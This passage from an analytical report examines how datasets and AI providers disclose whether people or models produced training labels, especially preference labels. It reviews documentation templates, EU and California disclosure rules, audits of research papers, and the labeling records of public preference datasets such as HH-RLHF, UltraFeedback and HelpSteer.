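An AI Usage Card would record most of what these answers omit. Wahle and colleagues introduced the card in 2023 to document how researchers used AI tools in a project. Its fields cover the tool, its purpose, how the researchers verified its output and how much human oversight there was, which is close to what a record of pre-annotated labels should cover.

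The difficulty is that an AI Usage Card describes the work behind a paper, so it mainly reaches that paper's reviewers and readers. University of Göttingen's *AI Usage Cards vs Datasheets for Datasets* shows how the card differs from a datasheet, using a fictional professor who has GPT-4 draft labels for 50,000 radiology reports, which radiologists then review and correct. The professor's AI Usage Card gives the GPT-4 version, the prompts, the radiologists' review and the model's error rate before that review. The datasheet gives the source of the reports, the annotation scheme and the agreement between annotators, but doesn't mention GPT-4.

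A hospital that downloaded the dataset with only its datasheet would think the radiologists had written the labels themselves. The web page presents the division between datasheet and card as good practice, and its comparison table describes the two documents as meeting different needs. This division doesn't work for labels, because GPT-4's part in drafting them is a fact about the dataset as well as the paper. The simplest remedy is to copy that part of the card into the datasheet.

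### Short forms or long ones

The main argument for a short form is that people are more likely to complete it properly. Pushkarna and colleagues studied how more than 18 people filled in Data Cards, whose template covers 31 themes. Participants tended to copy a finished card for a similar dataset, which carried errors into the new card. They also deleted sections that seemed irrelevant and wrote "N/A" when they were unsure. A copied answer about labeling is worse than a blank because readers can't tell that it describes a different dataset.

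A short form is also easier to enforce, because reviewers can check eight fields on every submission. Vanschoren and colleagues wanted the new requirement to be "as smooth as possible" and agreed with Croissant's developers on a minimal set of fields. The responsible-AI fields may also be harder to fill in consistently. In a user study that Croissant's developers presented at NeurIPS, people describing ten datasets agreed with one another more on the core fields than on the responsible-AI ones.

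However, short forms can end up with the questions that are easiest to answer. Pushkarna and colleagues found that broad yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions were the easiest but had relatively low utility. Questions about the decisions behind a dataset were the hardest, but the answers helped readers assess risks. The flag for synthetic data is one of the easy questions. When NeurIPS cut 20 properties to eight, it also dropped the one whose name would most directly remind an author to mention a labeling model.

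A long form gives an author several chances to mention a model used in labeling, since someone who leaves it out when describing the annotators may include it under software or sources of error. Writing long answers can also expose problems. One team that worked with Pushkarna and colleagues reported in its Data Card that nearly 40% of its labels for people's apparent age were "unknown". Reviewers couldn't tell whether this was acceptable, and their questions led to a discussion of when annotators should use that label. Gebru and colleagues oppose automating datasheets because they want dataset creators to reflect on their choices while writing.

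Extra questions help only if one of them covers whether a model helped produce the labels. An author can answer all 57 questions in the datasheet, or all 25 in CrowdWorkSheets, without mentioning a model whose labels people approved, while the eight NeurIPS fields, with their instructions, require the author to disclose it. A direct question matters most, and it would fit in any of these templates: "Did annotators see a model's output before settling a label, and if so, how often did they change it?"

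An author who doesn't know the answer should write "unknown", not "N/A". Gebru and colleagues did this for several questions in their sample datasheet, which describes a dataset that other people made.

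## What laws require developers to disclose about labels

Most dataset templates are voluntary, but some governments now require developers to publish facts about their training data. The European Union's public form is the most detailed. It has one section for data made by AI models and another for data labeled by people, but no clear place for a label that a model proposed and a person approved. California's law requires less detail. Some EU and Chinese rules deal with labeling more directly, but the resulting records go mainly to regulators.

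### The EU's public summary

The EU's AI Act requires every company or other body that offers a general-purpose AI model (the kind behind chatbots) in the EU to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train it. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (24 July 2025) contains the form they have to use, even if they give their models away under an open-source license.

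The summary covers every stage of training, including alignment, when developers use preference labels to shape a chatbot's behavior. It doesn't cover labels that a company uses only to test a model, so it can't show where a benchmark's ground truth came from.

The duty took effect on 2 August 2025. A new model must have its summary by the day it goes on the EU market, and models that were on the market before August 2025 must have theirs by 2 August 2027. The AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models, has had the power to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

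Providers of these older models may leave out information that they can't recover, or could recover only with a disproportionate burden, as long as they state and justify the gap. A developer that never recorded who or what made its labels could rely on this provision.

### Where an approved label belongs

Suppose a provider pays contractors to compare 20,000 pairs of chatbot answers. A model has already filled in a preference for each pair, which the contractors approve or change. The provider has to place these reviewed labels in one of the form's six sections on data sources.

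The provider commissioned these labels itself, so only sections 2.5 and 2.6 could apply. The first four sections cover free public datasets compiled by others (2.1), private datasets obtained from third parties (2.2), material scraped from the internet (2.3) and data from the provider's own users (2.4).

Section 2.5 covers synthetic data made "for training the model directly on the outputs of another AI model" and lists AI feedback as an example. If the contractors approved 97% of the proposed preferences, nearly all the labels are the same as a model's output, so the provider has good reason to report them in that section.

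However, section 2.5 excludes "the use of AI models to clean or enrich data", such as writing text descriptions of images. A model that proposes a preference also adds information to existing data. A provider could therefore argue that the model only enriched the pairs and that the contractors made the labels.

On that view, the dataset goes in section 2.6, which covers data that fits nowhere else and lists "datasets labelled by humans commissioned by the provider" among its examples. This is also defensible, because the contractors made the final decision on every label.

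The form's rule for overlaps doesn't resolve the question. A provider should report a dataset only in its most relevant category, "except in the case of synthetic data". The exception might mean that the provider should list the labels in both sections, or it might refer only to the placement rules in section 2.5, which put public synthetic datasets in 2.1 and synthetic datasets that a third party made for the provider in 2.5. Either way, the exception applies only if the labels are synthetic, which is the point in dispute.

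The choice of section affects what the public learns. In section 2.5, the provider has to name any general-purpose model on the market that it used. In section 2.6, the provider writes a narrative description and could mention only the contractors. Neither section has a field for the number of labels or for how often people changed the labels a model proposed.

Preferences are easier to place when they come entirely from humans or entirely from a model. Unaided human preferences belong in 2.6, and model preferences without human review belong in 2.5. For other kinds of label, even full automation might go unreported. If a model tags scraped web pages by topic, the provider could report the pages under 2.3, treat the tags as enrichment and never mention them.

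Readers have also misclassified ordinary human feedback. An article on the Spanish government's data portal, datos.gob.es (2025), gives RLHF as an example of synthetic data, although the template puts data that people generate for reinforcement learning in section 2.6. The mistake is understandable because the chatbot learns from a reward model's scores and people usually compare answers that a model wrote. A questionnaire from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, quoted in the center's *Google Transparency Report*, avoids the problem by counting human preferences between model-written answers as both human and model data.

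### What companies have published

Summaries were rare at first. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz had found five by 12 January 2026, which they assess in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026). Five days after enforcement began, the total was 39, according to AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, now lists 80 summaries in its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, along with 46 models that it thinks should have a summary but found none for.

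Five of the published summaries show how differently companies fill in the two sections. They are OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for the Gemini 3 Pro family, Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Muse Spark, and Hugging Face's July 2025 summary for its small open model SmolLM3.

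| Provider | Section 2.5: synthetic data | Section 2.6: other sources |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its own models, including GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, and unnamed specialized models | Data created by OpenAI and its vendors, for example with experienced professionals |
| Anthropic | Unnamed speech-to-text, language and vision-language models, some of them Anthropic's own | Acquired physical texts |
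| Google | The Gemini 3 family, and possibly internal and more specialized models | Data that Google acquires or generates in its business, or gets from its workforce |
| Meta | An unnamed "collection of generative AI models" | None |
| Hugging Face | Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B | None |

None of these entries identifies who made the preference labels. OpenAI's vendors may well have supplied some, but the example OpenAI gives is of professionals creating data that represents office work, not judging answers.

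Anthropic does mention "preference data used during reinforcement learning" in its general description of the training text, but doesn't give a source for it. Section 2.6 of its summary lists only physical texts, while Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* includes human annotation among the ways the company acquires data. A reader can't tell why the two documents differ. They may cover different models, or Anthropic may have counted purchased labels as private third-party data. It may also have drawn preferences from users' feedback buttons, which its summary reports under section 2.4.

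Google's general description includes "human-preference data", which suggests that people made the judgments. But in the Stanford report, Google states that "humans do not create new data" for its model, in answer to a question about both creating and annotating data. The two documents may describe different models, or Google may not count preferences as new data.

Meta's "no" under section 2.6 is harder to interpret. Elsewhere in the summary, Meta describes its training data as "curated and enriched by external vendor networks and Meta personnel". If that work included labeling, it would closely resemble the example in section 2.6. Meta might say it had already reported the data elsewhere. It uses the same phrase for its private third-party datasets, and the form discourages double reporting.

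Hugging Face's summary names the exact models but doesn't explain how they produced preferences. The company's blog post *SmolLM3* (2025) explains that, to train the model's reasoning mode, the team generated answers with a large Qwen model and a much smaller one, then marked the large model's answers "chosen" and the small model's "rejected". The labels came from a rule about which model was better, and neither a person nor a model compared the two answers. Section 2.5 is the right place for the answers, but a reader who saw only the summary could easily assume that Qwen had judged them.

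The AI Accountability Lab has noticed similar gaps. Its assessment *Claude Opus 5* (2026) criticizes Anthropic for not listing the models that generated synthetic data. SmolLM3's summary earned a B+ overall, but the lab's *SmolLM3-3B* (2026) gives the part on synthetic and other data 0% for usefulness.

### Trade secrets

Developers often treat how they select, combine and label training data as confidential because a competitor could copy it. The European Commission responded by requiring different amounts of detail for different sources. A provider has to identify its large public datasets, but it can describe a private dataset in general terms if it isn't publicly known. The provider doesn't have to disclose the proportions of its data sources, and it gives the total size only by picking one of three very broad ranges. The Commission says this protects "the precise manner in which providers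 curate the data and train their models".

Open Future, a European think tank, rejects much of this reasoning. Before the template appeared, it argued that trade secrets should not be a "blanket justification" for withholding information (Open Future, 2024). Four months after the new duty took effect, it complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had still not published meaningful summaries, and that the template itself diluted transparency.

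Trade secrets are a plausible reason to leave out proportions, but a weaker reason to leave out whether people reviewed a model's labels. A statement such as "contractors approved or corrected a model's proposals" gives a competitor little to copy. It probably reveals less than the names of labeling models, some of which Section 2.5 already requires providers to disclose.

The form's purpose better explains the omission. The Commission required specific details only where people need them to exercise their rights under EU law, and it was mainly concerned with copyright holders. An author who wants to know whether a company trained a model on their novel has little use for the origin of preference labels. That information would be useful to researchers, whom the Commission lists among the intended beneficiaries, but for now they depend on what providers choose to write in the optional comment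 boxes.

### California's AB 2013

AB 2013, a California law that took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. According to Johnston's *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, the summary must include the datasets' sources and owners and the number and types of data points. For labeled datasets, the statute defines the type of data point as the type of label. A developer must therefore disclose that its labels are, for example, preferences or safety ratings, but not who assigned them.

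The law also requires developers to disclose whether they used synthetic data generation, and they may explain its purpose if they choose. For the 20,000 reviewed preferences, answering "yes" would reveal little about how the labels were made, because the answer would be the same if models had written the responses and people had judged them unaided.

PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found that the first disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic gave broad descriptions without details of particular datasets. Johnston argues that Anthropic's disclosure appears to be entirely AI-generated, and that the company and its peers aren't taking the law seriously.

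Meta's general page on its training data closely follows the law's list of topics, though it doesn't name the law. It is unusually detailed about labels. Meta writes that they may show things like sentiment, topic, safety or "human ratings", and that it uses synthetic data to add "additional context like labels" to existing data. So Meta uses both human and model-generated labels, but the page doesn't give their proportions or link either kind to a particular model.

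The AI company xAI sued California at the end of December 2025, arguing that AB 2013 would violate its right to free speech and force it to reveal trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued.

### Labeling records for regulators

The AI Act has a separate set of rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or operate in medical devices. Article 10 includes annotation and labeling among the data-preparation steps that providers must manage properly. Annex IV requires technical documentation to cover, where relevant, the data's provenance and "labelling procedures".

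This wording suits reviewed labels better than the public summary does. If a model proposes each label and a contractor approves it, an honest account of the procedure has to mention the model. A provider could still write something vaguer, and because the documentation is for regulators, researchers and the public would not normally see it.

These rules were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to move the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

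China regulates the labeling work itself. Its interim measures on generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers to write clear annotation rules, train their annotators and check a sample of labels for accuracy. During an inspection, providers must explain their annotation rules and training data sources to the authorities. A national standard on the security of data annotation for generative AI, GB/T 45674-2025, has applied since November 2025.

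These checks don't show who made the labels. A company whose model labeled everything could check a sample just as easily as one that used human labelers, and the interim measures don't require either to tell the public which method it used.

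## Audits of what papers and dataset pages report

Legal disclosures cover only some models and rarely mention who made the labels, so most public information about labels comes from research papers and dataset pages. Several teams have audited large numbers of these documents, counting how often they report particular facts. The audits show in some detail how authors describe human annotators, but they show much less about model assistance, mainly because few checked for it.

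### Annotation tasks in language-processing papers

The largest audit covers research on language processing. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) searched six publication venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main scholarly society, for papers from 2018 to 2025 with phrases such as "manual annotation" or "human evaluation" in the title or abstract. They found 1,603 papers containing 2,667 annotation tasks. A task is one setup where annotators follow the same instructions on the same data, so a paper that used crowdworkers for one job and experts for another contributes two tasks.

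For each task, they recorded 26 categories of information. Authors usually reported the basic facts and often left out what a reader would need to judge the quality of the labels:

| Information | Tasks that report it |
|---|---|
| How the authors recruited annotators | 90.4% |
| Annotators' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items annotated | 86.0% |
| Annotation guidelines, in a reusable form | 34.1% |
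| Annotators' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Annotator training | 18.7% |

These rates are probably higher than those for the whole field, because authors who mention annotation in a title or abstract are likely to describe it more fully. Kunilovskaya and colleagues also drew a random sample of papers from the same venues and years. Where the two samples differed significantly, the average gap was about five percentage points, but a few reached 16 to 18 points.

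The audit also tested whether the ACL's Responsible NLP Checklist, introduced in 2022, had improved reporting. The checklist asks authors to reflect on their data, annotation and ethics. Kunilovskaya and colleagues scored each task by the share of applicable facts that were reported. Average scores rose steadily from 2018 to 2021, rose slightly in 2022 and then grew more slowly than before, with no clear jump.

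One possible reason for the slowdown is that the checklist formalized habits that were already spreading. It was based on a NeurIPS checklist from 2021, so many authors may have changed their reporting before the ACL version arrived. Tasks in which people rate a model's output also became much more common after 2022, and authors describe these less thoroughly than tasks that build a dataset. This shift doesn't fully explain the slowdown, because scores leveled off for both kinds of task at about the same time. The audit has no comparison group of papers that weren't subject to the checklist, so it can't show what would have happened without it.

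None of the 26 categories covers model assistance, such as whether annotators saw a model's output. They do include annotators' age, pay and political orientation, the measure of agreement and the method for settling disputes. A task in which people approved a model's labels would still qualify as human annotation, because people judged the data. If the paper reported nine of twelve applicable facts, the task would score 0.75 whether or not the paper mentioned that a model had proposed every label. These scores therefore cannot show whether the checklist changed reporting of model assistance.

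### Audits that used models as annotators

Kunilovskaya and colleagues used Gemini-3.1-Pro to read the full text of 1,603 papers and fill in the categories for each, because reading them closely would have taken people a very long time. This cost €8,300 in total.

To check the model, 12 researchers coded a separate set of papers by hand. At least two people read each paper, and a third settled any disagreement that remained after discussion. The resulting gold standard, or set of answers treated as correct, covers 72 tasks in 41 papers and cost about €6,300 in staff time. Gemini's agreement with it, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.606, while the human coders' agreement with one another before discussion was 0.585. The first figure uses the final answers and the second uses the original ones, so the team also compared Gemini with the coders' original answers and got 0.602. Gemini agreed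 with the coders about as well as they agreed with one another, though neither figure is high.

The test may still overstate the model's performance. The team dropped 20 of the 61 papers first chosen for the gold standard because coders found them too complicated or couldn't agree on how many tasks they contained. Open-ended text generation was also less common in the gold standard, appearing in only 10% of its papers, compared with 44% of those in the large dataset.

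Kunilovskaya and colleagues disclose the source of their labels unusually well. They named the large dataset Annotated-LLM and the hand-coded one Annotated-Gold, so anyone who finds the files can tell which answers came from a language model. The paper also names the model and prints its full instructions, so readers can find choices that affect the results. For example, one instruction told Gemini to mark annotators' education as reported whenever it rated them as highly expert, so some papers that never mentioned education would count as having reported it. The large dataset's labels on the seven-grade scale are unchecked, because the team tested the model on other papers and not on a random sample of the papers in that dataset.

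They argue that machine annotation now needs reporting standards to match those for human annotation. Their list includes:

- the exact model and version
- the prompts and decision rules
- how much of the material the model saw
- the settings for generating its answers
- how the researchers validated the answers and traced them to evidence

Their own paper includes most of this. However, the list is for labels that a model makes, and a standard for model-assisted labels would also need to cover what the annotator saw and how often the annotator changed it.

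*CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) provides an example of that second kind of record. The researchers tested how well AI systems can fill in Croissant metadata by reading dataset papers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 filled in 30 fields for each of 602 papers. Then 22 volunteers checked the entries for 102 of the papers against the papers themselves, with at least three ratings for each entry. They rated the model's entry fully correct in 83.4% of ratings and wrote a correction in 12.1%. In the release, the researchers label these 102 papers "gold" and the 500 unreviewed papers "silver", and they warn users not to treat the two as equivalent.

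Readers can therefore tell that the gold labels were reviewed and the silver ones were not. The correction rate shows that the volunteers didn't just approve every label, but it can't show which errors they missed because they had already seen the model's answer.

### Did a person or a machine make the labels?

An older audit, *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (Geiger, Yu and colleagues, 2019), examined where the labels came from in 164 papers about classifying posts on Twitter. Five students coded every paper independently and discussed their differences with a team leader, and then at least two team members rechecked each paper. Of the 74 papers with newly collected human labels, 18 gave no information about who the annotators were, and in 22 the authors had labeled the data themselves.

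A follow-up covered many more fields. For *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (Geiger, Cope and colleagues, 2021), the team drew a random sample of 200 papers published from 2013 to 2018 in the life, physical and social sciences. In 141 of them, the authors had built a new classifier, and the team recorded whether people had judged the individual items:

| Source of the labels | Papers |
|---|---|
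| People, for all items | 53 |
| People, for some items | 10 |
| Machine | 38 |
| Not stated, but probably people | 39 |
| Unclear, assumed to be people | 1 |

The "machine" papers mostly used scripts and numerical thresholds. For example, a label of high blood pressure counted as machine-made if a program assigned it whenever a reading passed a certain number, and as human if a doctor had made the diagnosis.

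The 39 papers in the fourth row never clearly stated whether a person or a machine had made the labels, so the team inferred from context that people were involved. Many medical papers, for instance, used diagnoses from patients' records without mentioning that a clinician had made them. The 39 papers make up 38% of the 103 that the audit counted as using human labels. The inference was reasonable for diagnoses recorded before 2019. It would be much weaker for a paper written today, when a language model could have made the same judgments.

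The question was also hard to answer consistently. At first, all the coders gave the same answer for only 37.5% of papers. They then discussed every disagreement, which usually arose because one coder had found a sentence that the others had missed.

Later audits added a category for AI. Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2025), in *Datasheets Aren't Enough*, had experts code 100 papers submitted to the NeurIPS datasets track between 2022 and 2024, including rejected ones. The form allowed several entries per dataset, each naming one kind of annotator. Four kinds were human, one was "AI Model" and one was an automatic process such as a fixed rule. No option covered a person working with a model. A coder could list people and a model separately, but that would look the same whether they had worked together or each labeled half of the data. Winata and colleagues point out that most checklists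 and datasheets make such mixed methods difficult to identify.

A second expert had reviewed all these codings, but the team then rechecked 100 of them with the help of GPT-4.1 mini and judged 26% to be wrong. Many of the mistakes were human annotations coded as model-generated. The exact figure is uncertain because the recheck used a model's output, but the result suggests that even specialists who read a paper closely often can't tell who made its labels.

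*TEDI* (Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues, 2025) gives a rare estimate of how common machine labels are, based on the documentation of 114 datasets containing human voices, most of them widely cited. It classed 28% of the annotations as synthetic, meaning that software or an AI system had produced them. Most of these were transcripts from speech recognition. Another 23% came from crowdsourcing, and 12% had no documented source. The categories can overlap, so a transcript that a program drafted and a crowdworker corrected could count under both. The estimate can't be applied to preference labels, because software was transcribing speech long before chatbots could compare answers.

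### Dataset pages

The papers in Arda and colleagues' collection documented an average of 19.2 of the 30 Croissant fields. More than 99% gave basic facts such as a name and description, but they filled in the responsible-AI fields, which include those on labeling, much less consistently. In the reviewed papers, 35.6% of the responsible-AI entries were empty, compared with 11.9% of the basic ones. The averages for the full collection depend mostly on the 500 papers that nobody checked, so Claude may have missed some information that those papers do report.

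The audit counted only what appeared in the paper itself, even if the dataset's web page had the answer. Those pages can also be incomplete. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024), an analysis of 7,433 dataset cards on Hugging Face, found that all five recommended sections were complete for 86.0% of the 100 most downloaded datasets, but for only 7.9% of datasets that nobody had downloaded.

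*The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) covers a smaller sample of 321 cards but examines each section's content. The general description was at least partly filled in on 68% of cards, compared with 17% for the section on how the dataset was created, where Hugging Face's template asks about annotators. Both studies measured whether card authors had written something, so a card with the single word "crowdworkers" could count as documenting its annotators.

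### Audits of data sources and companies

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace where AI training data comes from, has run some of the largest audits of datasets. According to Hutiri and colleagues, these audits have covered licensing, the countries and languages represented, and how and where the data was collected. They found that a dataset's license often conflicts with the licenses of the material it was built from. This is indirect evidence about labels. If licenses often get lost or altered as people reuse data, even though they are short, standardized and have legal consequences, informal notes about who labeled the data are unlikely to be preserved more reliably.

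Members of the Initiative have also measured how often developers disclose their training data. For *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), trained annotators collected details on 2,875 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face. The share of downloads going to models whose developers had disclosed available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Because the share is weighted by downloads, the drop partly reflects which models became popular, and individual developers may not have become more secretive. Either way, most downloads now go to models whose training labels outsiders can't audit.

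The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, scores AI companies on how much they disclose. The center asks companies how they obtain data, including from human annotators and from models, so the index could in principle cover labels that no paper describes. But it depends on the companies' answers, which can leave the source of the labels unclear, as Google's did for human preference data.

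### What silence in a document can mean

If a paper doesn't mention a model, its authors may still have used one. Auditors have handled this differently. Geiger and colleagues assumed that people had made the labels when the context suggested it. In Hutiri and colleagues' audit, a "no" means only that the information is absent. Kunilovskaya and colleagues' instructions were to answer "no" on annotator training whether authors wrote that there was none or didn't mention it, but they warn that missing reports are not evidence that a practice was absent.

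Authors seldom report what they didn't do. In the Twitter audit, 34 of the 74 papers with new human labels did not report whether several annotators had labeled the same items, and only three stated that they had not. Authors who used no model would likewise rarely think to mention it, so the papers that don't mention model use will include many with unaided labels as well as those with undisclosed assistance.

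This makes it impossible to estimate how common model assistance is from disclosures alone. If every disclosure is accurate, then

share of papers that disclose assistance = share that used it × share of those users that disclose it

The share of papers that disclose model assistance doesn't establish how many used it. If an audit finds that 5% disclose it, 5% may have used a model and all reported it, or 50% may have used one and a tenth of those reported it. Similarly, a rise in disclosures over time could mean that authors are using models more or reporting them more. To separate use from reporting, researchers need information from outside the documents, such as annotation logs or anonymous surveys of authors.

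Even a direct statement that annotators worked unaided shows only what the authors believed. If annotators used a chatbot without telling the authors, auditors can't detect it by reading the paper or dataset page.

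## How public preference datasets were labeled and what their records say

Audits count how often authors describe their annotators, but they don't trace a label from the annotator to the people who later train on it. Public preference datasets can be traced this way because researchers reuse a fairly small number of them, and each has papers, copies and catalog entries to follow. The papers that introduced these datasets usually disclose whether people or models judged the responses, but that information tends to disappear when others convert, copy or cite the data.

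### People as annotators: HH-RLHF and OpenAssistant

Anthropic released HH-RLHF ("HH" for helpful and harmless) in April 2022. Crowdworkers wrote requests to Anthropic's models and chose between the responses. Anthropic collected separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness. According to *Helpful and Harmless AI Alignment Training Improves Performance*, a republished introduction to the dataset's paper, Anthropic mostly let the crowdworkers interpret the two words "as they see fit". Each label therefore records one crowdworker's idea of a helpful or harmless answer.

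OpenAssistant followed in April 2023. Volunteers wrote its prompts and responses in several languages, and rated responses for quality, creativity and humor. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) lists about 18,000 pairs in OpenAssistant and about 118,000 in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, and gives the annotator of both datasets as "Human".

That entry is probably right for HH-RLHF, partly because the dataset came out seven months before ChatGPT, when crowdworkers had few chatbots to consult apart from the one they were judging. OpenAssistant came out about five months after ChatGPT, so a volunteer could have asked ChatGPT for an opinion. Wang and colleagues' HelpSteer3 paper describes the quality controls on both projects as limited.

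### GPT-4 as the annotator: UltraFeedback and Nectar

Human preferences were slow and expensive to collect, and the public datasets were small or covered only a few tasks. For UltraFeedback, released in October 2023, Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 instead of human annotators. They noted that people often assume annotators are human "by default".

UltraFeedback contains 63,967 prompts from six public collections, including one of conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT. Each prompt has four responses, one from each of four models drawn at random from a pool of 17. GPT-4 read the four responses together and scored each one from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a written reason.

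GPT-4 was also one of the 17 models that generated responses for UltraFeedback, so it scored some of its own. Wang and colleagues point out that GPT-4 tends to prefer its own answers and those of models trained to answer like it. The UltraFeedback paper discloses both of GPT-4's roles, but readers of a short record that named it only as the annotator would miss this possible bias.

The 2024 version of the paper also reports a small human check, in which three students independently compared 400 pairs, 100 of them from UltraFeedback. GPT-4 agreed with the students about as often as they agreed with one another. UltraFeedback's labels therefore barely qualify for the "sampled" grade of the seven-grade scale, since the check covered only 100 of the dataset's 340,025 pairs.

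Nectar, released in November 2023, also used GPT-4 as its annotator and took some of its prompts from HH-RLHF. The same prompt can therefore have a crowdworker's label in HH-RLHF and a GPT-4 label in Nectar.

### HelpSteer and OpenAI's terms of use

NVIDIA released HelpSteer in the same month as Nectar, but used human annotators. In *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) gave quality as one of two reasons for not using GPT-4. Its biases as an annotator were unclear, and they found its labels hard to trust without human validation.

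The other reason was that OpenAI's terms prohibited customers from using its output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". GPT-4 labels are output, so a company that trains a chatbot on them may be building a competitor. The HelpSteer paper described such training as "potentially litigious" and questioned whether anyone could truly open-source data that GPT-4 had labeled.

A dataset's license doesn't settle how its labels may be used. Stanford AIMS Lab's catalog entry *UltraFeedback* lists the dataset under the MIT license, which permits almost any use, but Cui and colleagues could license only their own rights in the data. Someone who checked the license without knowing that GPT-4 had made the labels would have no reason to look up OpenAI's terms.

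People labeled HelpSteer without help from models. The vendor Scale AI wrote about half of the 10,459 prompts, and the rest came from templates. An NVIDIA model wrote four responses to each prompt. After completing a training course and a test on 35 responses, about 200 contractors in the United States scored each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least two people reviewed each annotation, and NVIDIA released 37,120 scored responses under a license that allows commercial use.

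NVIDIA took even more care with HelpSteer3-Preference in 2025. Many of its prompts came from conversations with ChatGPT, so Wang and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's earlier replies with text from other models. They also signed an agreement with Mistral that allowed them to publish responses from two of its models. Their ban on annotators using language models fits the same policy, because an annotator who copied ChatGPT's verdict would have put OpenAI's output back into the data.

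License terms therefore give buyers and users a reason to ask who made the labels. The HelpSteer3 paper compares nine datasets in a table with one column for the annotator and another for commercial use. The same terms could also discourage disclosure, since a developer that had trained on forbidden labels would have a reason to describe them vaguely.

### Datasets that mix human and model labels

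By late 2024, some of the most prominent releases mixed human and model labels. The 2024 Skywork-Reward collection combines labels from people, GPT-4 and the reward model ArmoRM. It is one of the better-documented mixtures because its paper has a table of who or what judged each source dataset. Wang and colleagues describe INF-ORM-Preference, released in December 2024, as another combination of datasets labeled by people or models.

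Skywork-Reward mixes human-labeled pairs with others, so no single grade fits the whole dataset. Its human pairs include HelpSteer2, an NVIDIA dataset for which several people judged each item independently. A developer who wants only the human pairs has to find them by source, which is possible with the table in the paper but may not be with a short description elsewhere.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used four public datasets in *How Humans Help LLMs*, a study of how to monitor and pay annotators, and described each in a sentence or two. They state that people annotated HelpSteer and GPT-4 annotated UltraFeedback. They describe a later Skywork release of about 77,000 pairs only as a curated subset of public preference data. The fourth dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, has 83,000 entries "annotated along two dimensions", harmlessness and helpfulness, but they don't specify who or what annotated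 them. Readers would have to check the dataset's own paper, by Ji and colleagues, before assigning a grade.

### Releases from 2025 and 2026

Since 2025, some developers have kept paying people for preference labels, as with HelpSteer3-Preference, while others have stopped using human annotators altogether. Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to annotate data, despite having the strongest models.

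In the second group, *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to get good training data from fewer labels. Thirty openly available models can answer each prompt. A reward model predicts the quality of every answer and estimates how uncertain each prediction is, and the system uses these predictions to pick two answers. Another language model, the judge, scores both from 1 to 5 on UltraFeedback's four qualities, and the answer with the higher average is labeled as preferred. The new label then helps train the reward model used to pick the next pairs.

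Models therefore determine both which comparisons enter the dataset and their results. Recording only the judge's name would leave out how the comparisons were selected. Melikidze and colleagues write that they don't aim to fully replace human judgments and used a model judge to make large, controlled comparisons affordable.

ActiveUltraFeedback also labeled new pairs for prompts from UltraFeedback, Skywork and the Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 3 preference mixture. A prompt with a human label in Skywork can therefore appear with a model's label in an ActiveUltraFeedback dataset. The 2025 Skywork project created the same difficulty on a larger scale by having models relabel items from a pool of human-labeled pairs.

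Another method, used for SmolLM3's preference labels, needs no judge because a rule favors the response from the larger of two models. Melikidze and colleagues report that the method also helped to train Olmo 3, another openly available chatbot. They compared their own system with a version by Geng and colleagues that pairs Qwen models with 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. The method's labels count as "unchecked" because no person looks at them, but a useful record would also need to show that no model judged them.

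Here are the datasets side by side. "As recorded" means that the grade depends on the published description of what annotators did.

| Dataset | Source of prompts and responses | Who or what judged the responses | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (2022) | Crowdworkers; Anthropic's models | Crowdworkers | Unaided, as recorded |
| OpenAssistant (2023) | Volunteers for both | Volunteers | Unaided, as recorded |
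| UltraFeedback (2023) | Six public collections; 17 models | GPT-4 | Sampled |
| Nectar (2023) | Public collections; several models | GPT-4 | Model-generated, finer grade unclear |
| HelpSteer (2023) | Scale AI and templates; one NVIDIA model | About 200 contractors | Unaided, as recorded |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (2024) | Not given by Liu and colleagues | Not given by Liu and colleagues | Unclear from their description |
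| HelpSteer2-Preference (2024) | Mostly ChatGPT users; models | Three to five people per pair | Unaided, as recorded |
| Skywork-Reward (2024) | Seven existing datasets | People, GPT-4 and ArmoRM | Mixed |
| INF-ORM-Preference (2024) | Existing datasets | People and models | Mixed |
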